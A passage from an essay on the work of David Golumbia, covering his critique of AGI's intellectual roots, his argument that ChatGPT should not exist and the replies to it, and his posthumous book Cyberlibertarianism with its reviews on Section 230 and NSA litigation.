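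The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the historical case more fully in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), arguing that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres traced the descent in a conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In Torres's account, early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism, the hope of going beyond humanity. From the 1970s, genetic engineering, and later nanotechnology and AI, offered faster means to these ends. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s and then helped found longtermism,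 which gives great weight to the far future.

Golumbia's historical claim needed this sort of evidence, which names people and the groups they belonged to. But Gebru and Torres also say that racism and other prejudices remain widespread in the AGI movement "as a result", and the movement's origins alone can't show that. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, yet researchers now use correlation to measure racial discrimination. As evidence of present attitudes, Torres cataloged egregious statements and noted that several leading longtermists had cited Murray with approval. Torres also remarked that once you start looking for such attitudes they "pop up everywhere". A search that thorough might find them in any large movement, so the catalog needs a comparison group.

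### ChatGPT Should Not Exist

Golumbia posted his second essay on Medium on December 14, 2022. Bradley J. Fest, who teaches English at Hartwick College, quotes the main steps of its argument in *Teaching Without Computers*, a talk from September 2026. David Auerbach had complained that Golumbia's first book was too easy on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2022 Golumbia attacked that technology on grounds unrelated to explicit rules.

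His starting point was the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and two co-authors. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Bender and her colleagues concluded that the resulting text has no "communicative intent" behind it and no model of the world or the reader. Bender had illustrated the idea in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller. Weil, who profiled Bender for *New York* magazine, calls it the octopus paper. In it, two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It does well at small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't give any useful advice because it has no experience of bears.

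On December 4, 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Golumbia built his argument on that remark:

1. A stochastic parrot produces likely text and means nothing by it.
2. Altman holds that he and everyone else are stochastic parrots.
3. So on Altman's view nobody means anything by what they say, and meaning does not exist.
4. The view that human life is meaningless is nihilism, so Altman's view is nihilism.
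5. Generative AI rests on this view, and nobody who cares about human life would build it. It should not exist.

The third step does not follow from the first two. Altman accepted the label for people, but he did not say he accepted Bender's account of what it implies. Three statements cannot all be true: that stochastic parrots mean nothing, that people are stochastic parrots, and that people mean things. Golumbia assumed that Altman would reject the third, but Altman could just as well reject the first. If he did, he was saying that human speech also comes from prediction, that people plainly mean things by it, and that working by prediction therefore does not stop a system from meaning something. On this reading, both people and language models can mean things. This view may be false, but it is the opposite of nihilism and a more natural belief for someone sending a message to the public.

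Golumbia could have answered that the phrase already had a definition, and that anyone who uses the phrase accepts the definition. But people often adopt a hostile label as a joke. Aaronson (2026), for example, titled a post about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He then added a note because people on social media were scolding him for demeaning the machines.

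The first premise is also open to dispute. Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar, describes Bender as retreating to the position that the essence of language is "speaker's intent". But if a program prints a bus timetable, the line for the number 9 means that the bus leaves at noon, whether or not anyone intended it. Golumbia had criticized Chomsky in 2009 for locating language in the individual mind and neglecting the life that speakers share. He could have reconciled the two positions by saying that people can intend things only because they share a life, and that a language model does not share it. That argument is better than the one about Altman, and it would apply to ChatGPT regardless of what Altman tweeted.

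The fourth step uses "meaning" in two senses, a fault that also appears throughout Golumbia's first book. Whether a sentence means something is a separate question from whether a life is worth living. A newborn baby's life matters a great deal, even though the baby means nothing by its noises. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there were definite facts about what words mean, but this did not commit him to thinking life worthless.

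ChatGPT might be useful even if Altman were a nihilist, so Golumbia also needed a claim about what it does. He wrote that the despair of people in creative work "is the point" of generative AI. A survey of writers and illustrators could measure the despair, but showing that anyone intended it would require evidence from inside the companies. He tied this despair to fascism through the historian Fritz Stern, author of *The Politics of Cultural Despair*. The comparison is awkward for him because the despairing people in Stern's book were themselves critics of culture, three German writers who loathed modern commercial society and whose gloom helped prepare their readers for Nazism. Stern did not accuse engineers of imposing despair on them.

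### A classroom and a computer scientist

Fest calls the essay "criminally under-read" and takes Altman's tweet at face value, saying there is no reason not to. His own argument is better because it is about practice. He says people give their lives meaning partly by making things, including by struggling to write a paragraph, and a student who hands the paragraph to a chatbot loses that chance. His argument connects the two senses of "meaning" that Golumbia conflated, and it does not depend on what anyone at OpenAI believes.

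Fest reported 20 percent of his students for breaches of academic integrity in 2023–24. In the spring of 2026 he moved all writing in two courses into the classroom, on paper. He had to cut about a third of the material, and the essays were shorter but, he thought, tighter. His grading time fell by about 40 percent. Students said in a survey that their attention had improved, though the strongest complained that they had no time to revise. With only one semester and no comparison class, there is no way to tell whether the results came from removing chatbots, removing laptops and phones, or the teacher's new enthusiasm. Fest's remedy is much milder than Golumbia's. He wants uncritical use of generative AI out of a great many classrooms, and he still allows laptops in his advanced courses.

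In February 2023, two months after Golumbia's essay, Aaronson asked the same question in *Should GPT exist?* and answered yes, for the time being. He was then working at OpenAI on a way to mark AI text so that others could detect it. His main reason was curiosity about the first nonhuman thing that could hold an intelligent conversation. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He thought wonder should outweigh fear until its harms reached even 0.001 percent of the harms society accepts from cars, power saws and toasters. He also recalled that campaigners against nuclear power had been sure they were saving the world but, in his view, had helped to keep it burning fossil fuels.

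Aaronson was mostly answering people who thought the technology dangerous, so a count of deaths does little to answer Golumbia, who objected to what it would do to writing and to people's sense of their own worth. Aaronson listed cheating on term papers among the worst harms so far and regarded it as minor, while Fest considered it a catastrophe. Aaronson also found it odd to call GPT a dumb autocomplete and want it shut down as terrifying, but something worthless can still do harm, as counterfeit money can ruin a currency. His stronger objection to Golumbia was practical, since a ban would need government force or lasting boycotts and shaming. He also noticed that two camps that despised each other, one worried about bias and corporate greed and the other about human extinction, were converging on the same demand to shut generative AI down. Ironically, Golumbia shared this demand with Yudkowsky,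 who by the spring of 2023 wanted AI development stopped and, according to Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, would have had "rogue data centers" bombed.

Aaronson had also guessed that a model clever enough to be frightening might prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of it, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. A month earlier OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, which Aaronson (2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper horribly written but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her description counts heavily against Fest's statement, made less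 than three weeks before, that generative AI cannot originate anything. The results also make it much harder to dismiss AGI as impossible, although mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work. They have no bearing on whether AI researchers inherited ideas from eugenics or lean to the right. They also don't settle whether a model means anything by a proof, because a proof checker tests only the logic. Golumbia's worry about despair has, if anything, spread to mathematicians. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, and urges them to decide which mathematics is worth doing.

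## Death, the posthumous book and its reception, 2023 to 2026

Golumbia died of cancer on September 14, 2023, aged 60. De Boever recalls that the journal boundary 2 had recently elected him to the six-person team that would succeed its longtime editor, Paul Bové. About a month before his death, Golumbia wrote to Gerard that his last book, *Cyberlibertarianism*, was "almost finished and now it's not clear it ever will be". Gerard advised him to leave the details to his editor.

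The University of Minnesota Press completed the nearly 500-page book and published it in November 2024. George Justice, an English professor and provost at the University of Tulsa, wrote the foreword. He had been Golumbia's friend for decades and regarded the book as the main work of Golumbia's life.

### The argument of the book

Golumbia had sketched the subject in Jacobin in 2013, and he kept his later definition of cyberlibertarianism as the belief that digital technology is or should be beyond democratic oversight. DataEthics' *The Internet Was Never Democratic*, a Danish essay based on the book, quotes a passage in which he reduces the belief to a paradox. According to the belief, mass computerization makes people free, so a government that interferes with it makes them less free. Society may therefore steer computing only through markets or something like them, and people must give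 up their political power over a technology that is supposed to liberate them.

The middle step is the doubtful one, because someone can believe that email made dissidents freer and still want a law against selling their messages to advertisers. Golumbia thought that people on the left often missed this because opponents of regulation argued in terms of rights. In a 2022 reading from the manuscript, quoted by Paris Marx, he said that declared opponents of the right end up defending "the rights of companies like Google to do exactly as they wish". Meanwhile public education, labor conditions and the regulation of business stall.

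*Cyberlibertarianism* (Golumbia, 2024) has three parts. The opening chapters describe cyberlibertarianism and the people who spread it, and end with a case study of Section 230, an American law. The middle chapters, headed "Myths of Cyberlibertarianism", begin with the printing press. Golumbia argues that enthusiasts misunderstand the effects of both the press and the internet when they say the internet will break the power of gatekeepers as Gutenberg's press broke the clergy's. He then discusses "free culture" and political words such as "decentralization".

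In *The Uses of Disorder*, a review from December 2024, Alexander Galloway gives an example of what such words can hide. The internet's basic protocols let any machine connect to any other without permission from a central authority, yet a large share of the internet runs on computers rented from Amazon. "Decentralized" correctly describes the rules for connecting machines, but not who owns them. Galloway also points out that people often need what the less fashionable word in each pair describes. Privacy requires that some things be closed, and a centralized service can be cheaper to run.

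Golumbia's treatment of "free" and "open" software is more contentious. He placed its roots closer to anarcho-capitalists such as Murray Rothbard, who wanted markets to replace the state, than to Marx. But his targets also include Wikipedia, which volunteers write and a charity runs, and it's hard to see what is capitalist about it. If his phrase about "market-like" mechanisms covers Wikipedia, it also covers most voluntary cooperation, including the free online journal he helped run.

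DataEthics summarizes Golumbia's explanation of how a right-wing belief came to look left-wing. In the 1960s the New Left sought political power through protests, elections and associations, while the New Communalists gave up on politics and left to build communities. Their handbook was Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, and in 1985 Brand helped bring the same hopes to the WELL, an early online community. Golumbia regarded the communalists as libertarians in hippie clothing. By 1985 many of their communes had collapsed or fallen under authoritarian leaders, which DataEthics treats as a warning about the internet.

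The last part, "Cyberfascism", is a single chapter of about 60 pages. Golumbia traces a path from anarcho-capitalism through social media and WikiLeaks to the alt-right and to neoreaction, whose best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, wants a monarchy in place of American democracy. The chapter also discusses Tim May, an engineer who wrote the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto". May belonged to the cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption as a defense against the state, and he was virulently bigoted against Black people, Jews and Latinos. Golumbia wanted to show why May's bigotry and his libertarianism went together so easily. One reason is that a country without a government has no laws against discrimination. But May's motives are little evidence of why other people use encryption, which also protects card payments on the web.

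### Section 230

Golumbia devoted 42 pages to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. The law was a response to a lawsuit against Prodigy, an early online service, over an unidentified user's claim that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the claim because the company screened its message boards for offensive material. A service that removed nothing would have been less likely to be held liable. The accusation was probably fair. According to the course notes *Moderation and §230*, Stratton Oakmont inspired *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

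Congress reversed the result. If a user of a neighborhood forum falsely writes that a local plumber robs his customers, the plumber can sue the user, but under Section 230 he can't sue the forum as though it had written the post. He can sue the forum's owner if the owner wrote it. The law also protects an owner who deletes the post in good faith. The immunity doesn't extend to federal crimes, and in 2018 Congress removed it for some cases involving sex trafficking.

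Section 230 can be very hard on victims. Sarah Jones, a high school teacher and cheerleader, sued over posts about her on TheDirty.com, a site that courted malicious and often defamatory gossip. An appeals court held that the law protected the man who ran the site. Google later dropped the site from its search results, and it went offline in 2023. The episode suits Golumbia's argument well, because a private company could still limit the gossip's reach after a court had found the site's owner immune.

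Golumbia thought that defenders of Section 230 keep courts and legislatures away from a powerful industry while they talk about free speech. His chapter title pairs the law with "multistakeholderism", an arrangement that lets companies, though unelected, make rules for the internet alongside governments and advocacy groups.

Some defenders of Section 230 fit his description. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (2026), David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for keeping the law strong. *Gonzalez v Google, Section 230 & the Future of Permissionless Innovation* (2022), another defense, appeared on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose motto is "Keeping politicians' hands off the Net & everything else related to technology". Golumbia had noted in Jacobin that members of this group call themselves cyberlibertarians.

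They answer that Section 230 protects the people who post at least as much as it protects the companies. Inserra credits the law for a web where millions of Americans speak, organize and do business. Szóka and Kazaryan (2020), in *Section 230*, point out that Wikipedia, Yelp, TripAdvisor and the comment pages of most news sites also depend on what users write. Godwin (2020), in *Former Rep. Chris Cox Used His Testimony At Tuesday's Senate Hearing*, complains that even thoughtful lawmakers blame the statute for everything that bothers them about the internet.

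The point about small sites is a serious problem for Golumbia. A volunteer who runs a neighborhood forum can't afford to fight a libel suit, and without immunity would probably delete any post that drew a lawyer's letter, true or not. Google can afford to fight many such suits, so repeal could leave the largest companies with fewer rivals. Not all of the law's defenders seem to be allies of Google, either. Critics of the 2018 change, who included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sex Workers Outreach Project, worried about the safety of sex workers, among other things.

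The politics have also become more mixed than his left-right scheme suggests. Blaszczyk (2024), in *Section 230 Reform, Liberalism, and Their Discontents*, observes that the modern right and the modern left both attack Section 230, each wanting to impose its own vision on digital culture. Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, calls for repeal because the liability shield harms children and democracy, an argument close to Golumbia's. But in the 2022 reading that Paris Marx quotes, Golumbia said that the belief spreads less through political parties than by changing the terms in which people argue, so a Republican's support for repeal doesn't refute him.

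Golumbia's definition of a cyberlibertarian fits people who say that Congress has no business regulating the internet at all, but not those who merely think that Congress chose well when it passed Section 230 in 1996. The second group accepts that an elected Congress had the right to pass the law, and later to narrow it, however much Google likes the original choice. Golumbia needed to distinguish the two groups but habitually treated them as one, which caused much of the quarrel over his book.

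### Friendly and unfriendly reviewers

Galloway, a media theorist and programmer, accepts the main thesis. He credits Golumbia with "a mountain of evidence" and adds that a list of the real socialists among the founders of computer culture would be very short. As someone fond of open-source software, he winced at some of the details. He also thinks many of the people Golumbia calls libertarians are ordinary liberals. Few readers will object to Golumbia placing Elon Musk or Peter Thiel on the right, but Galloway calls the case "more labored" for Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, or danah boyd, who studies social media. To place them there, Golumbia has to use "liberal" in John Locke's old sense, meaning a believer in individual liberty, private property and markets. Galloway was persuaded, but only after rehearsing each step of the argument.

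He names artificial intelligence as the book's one large omission, and guesses that Golumbia left it out because it would have made a long book much longer. He argues that it belongs because AI companies treat the enormous amounts of text and pictures they need as free for the taking, and because they rely on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A principle that people associate with free speech thus gives companies free raw material. This argument naturally extends what Golumbia wrote about "free" and "open", and it agrees with his earlier sympathy for the film studios over SOPA. It fits his definition less well, because a company that pleads fair use is asking a court to apply the law to it.

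Galloway's other reason concerns diffusion models, which generate pictures. Engineers add random noise to images and train the model to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a picture that matches a written request. Galloway sees this as the cyberlibertarian pattern of making a new order out of disorder. The comparison is elegant, but the use of randomness has no particular politics, since courts also use it to pick juries.

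Publishers Weekly's review, *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), called the book "hit-or-miss". The reviewer found it most persuasive on how companies benefit from talk of "digital rights", citing the example of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which denounces government surveillance but, on Golumbia's account, keeps quiet when companies make money from users' data. The reviewer considered the evidence that EFF is an industry front only circumstantial. For instance, Golumbia noted that one of its privacy campaigns "aligned precisely with Apple's marketing strategy", but Apple might equally have noticed that customers value privacy. The reviewer also complained that Golumbia credited Google with leading the defeat of SOPA without saying how it did so or how he knew.

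Patrick D. Anderson's *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, in the journal Logos, is by far the harshest review. Anderson studies WikiLeaks and the cypherpunks, and he discloses that Golumbia's book attacks one of his articles. He allows that Golumbia's illness may explain some of the book's faults, but he judges it as he would any other scholarship because the manuscript had passed peer review. He much prefers *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, and finds only the chapter on the printing press decent in the new book.

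Anderson objects that Golumbia never defines "democracy", and that "left-wing" and "right-wing" in the book amount to "good" and "bad". The book does define its title term, and Publishers Weekly quotes the definition. Anderson supports the objection with an example. Golumbia praised bipartisanship over SOPA as "the real form of cooperation in democracies". But when the journalist Glenn Greenwald welcomed an ordinary bipartisan alliance against extending the Patriot Act, between the Democratic congressman Dennis Kucinich and the Republican congressman Ron Paul, Golumbia treated it as "syncretic", a term he used for fascist attempts to recruit from the left.

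Anderson's complaint about sources is also well founded. Golumbia discusses Edward Snowden, who leaked the surveillance files of the National Security Agency (NSA), over roughly 40 pages but, according to Anderson, cites nothing Snowden wrote. He discusses Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, over almost 20 pages and cites one primary source. Neglecting primary sources led to at least one avoidable mistake. Golumbia criticized Snowden for attacking the government and sparing defense contractors, but Snowden's memoir has a chapter on contractors.

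Golumbia justified his approach by calling cyberlibertarianism "inchoate", meaning that its leading figures often hide their politics. Anderson replies that this excuses Golumbia from reading them. Galloway admired a similar move, in which Golumbia argued that readers accept his evidence but go on believing the opposite, and counted this resistance as part of what he was describing. Both moves are flawed because they treat denial as a disguise and disagreement as a symptom, so nothing anyone says can count against the theory.

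### Hepting, Jewel and Moalin

Anderson's most specific charge concerns lawsuits over NSA surveillance. Anderson says Golumbia wrote that "the Ninth Circuit's ruling" in Hepting v. AT&T had found the agency's bulk collection of phone records constitutional, but cited a news article about Jewel v. National Security Agency. He adds that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, never ruled on Hepting, and that Jewel dates from 2011.

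The court records support him on the main point but contradict him on both details. The article is dated August 17, 2021, the day the Ninth Circuit decided Jewel, so Golumbia evidently did mix up the cases. But the court had ruled on Hepting almost ten years earlier. AT&T customers had sued the company for helping the NSA eavesdrop without warrants, and in 2008 Congress gave phone companies retroactive immunity. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld that immunity and described its constitutionality as the only issue before it. The court did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful, and it noted that Congress had left claims against the government intact.

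Jewel was one of those claims. The customers filed it in September 2008, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. A lower court dismissed it, but the Ninth Circuit revived it on the day of the Hepting ruling. It failed in 2021 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their own communications. The court also upheld a refusal to let them see the classified evidence. That bears out Anderson's complaint that the NSA held the only proof and could withhold it. Golumbia could not properly cite either case to show that judges had approved the program.

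Anderson's next example matters more because a court did consider the program's legality. In United States v. Moalin (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of four men for raising money for the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Golumbia, who was trying to show that Snowden had exposed no real wrongdoing, took this to mean that nobody had collected the men's phone records illegally. But the article he cited is titled "Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules", FISA being the main American law on intelligence surveillance. The court upheld the convictions even though it found the collection illegal.

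One of Anderson's examples is weaker. Golumbia claimed that Assange had worked with Roger Stone, an ally of Donald Trump, to influence the 2016 election. He cited a New York Times article which reported that newly released records shed "no new light" on whether the two had been in direct contact before the vote. Anderson says the article contradicts Golumbia's claim, but it only fails to support it. Anderson also says that he checked dozens of citations across every chapter and found similar faults in almost all of them, but he sets out only a handful.

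The lawsuits also complicate Golumbia's picture of EFF, whose lawyers represented the customers in both Hepting and Jewel. An industry front would be unlikely to sue AT&T on behalf of its customers. Golumbia could have replied that EFF sued AT&T for helping the government, which doesn't show how EFF views companies that exploit the data themselves. He may have been right on that narrower claim.

### Later uses of the work

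Chris Gilliard discussed the book with Paris Marx in January 2025 on "The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism", an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Anderson cites the conversation as evidence that even Golumbia's friends had urged him to engage more closely with what his opponents said. Gilliard was then preparing a book called *Luxury Surveillance*, which shares its title with an earlier essay he wrote with Golumbia.

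In April 2025 Virginia Commonwealth University held an afternoon event in Golumbia's memory called "Critique as Care". Later that month b2o began publishing a special issue, *Critique as Care* (2025). Several contributors took up his old subjects. Adin Lears wrote on Bitcoin, Rian Johnson on how scholars decide which video games deserve study, and Adam Dean on how private business took over the public internet.

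In the Danish essay, DataEthics calls the book "largely overlooked" and uses it to explain the gathering on September 4, 2025, at which the heads of the big technology companies courted President Trump. It argues that authoritarianism had been part of the internet's ideals from the start, so the executives were not being opportunists. Opportunism seems the simpler explanation, since large companies have much to gain from any president's goodwill. One could test it by looking at how the same executives treated Democratic presidents.

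The essay's main objection to Golumbia is that it is hard to tell what he wanted instead. His epilogue, "Computers without Cyberlibertarianism", is four pages long, but he did name some remedies elsewhere in the book, including licensing, regulation and the abolition of some technologies. Galloway describes Golumbia's ideal as a strong democratic state with good public institutions and educated citizens. According to a note at the end of the English version, ChatGPT helped translate the essay. Fest is among the readers of Golumbia's own essay against ChatGPT.
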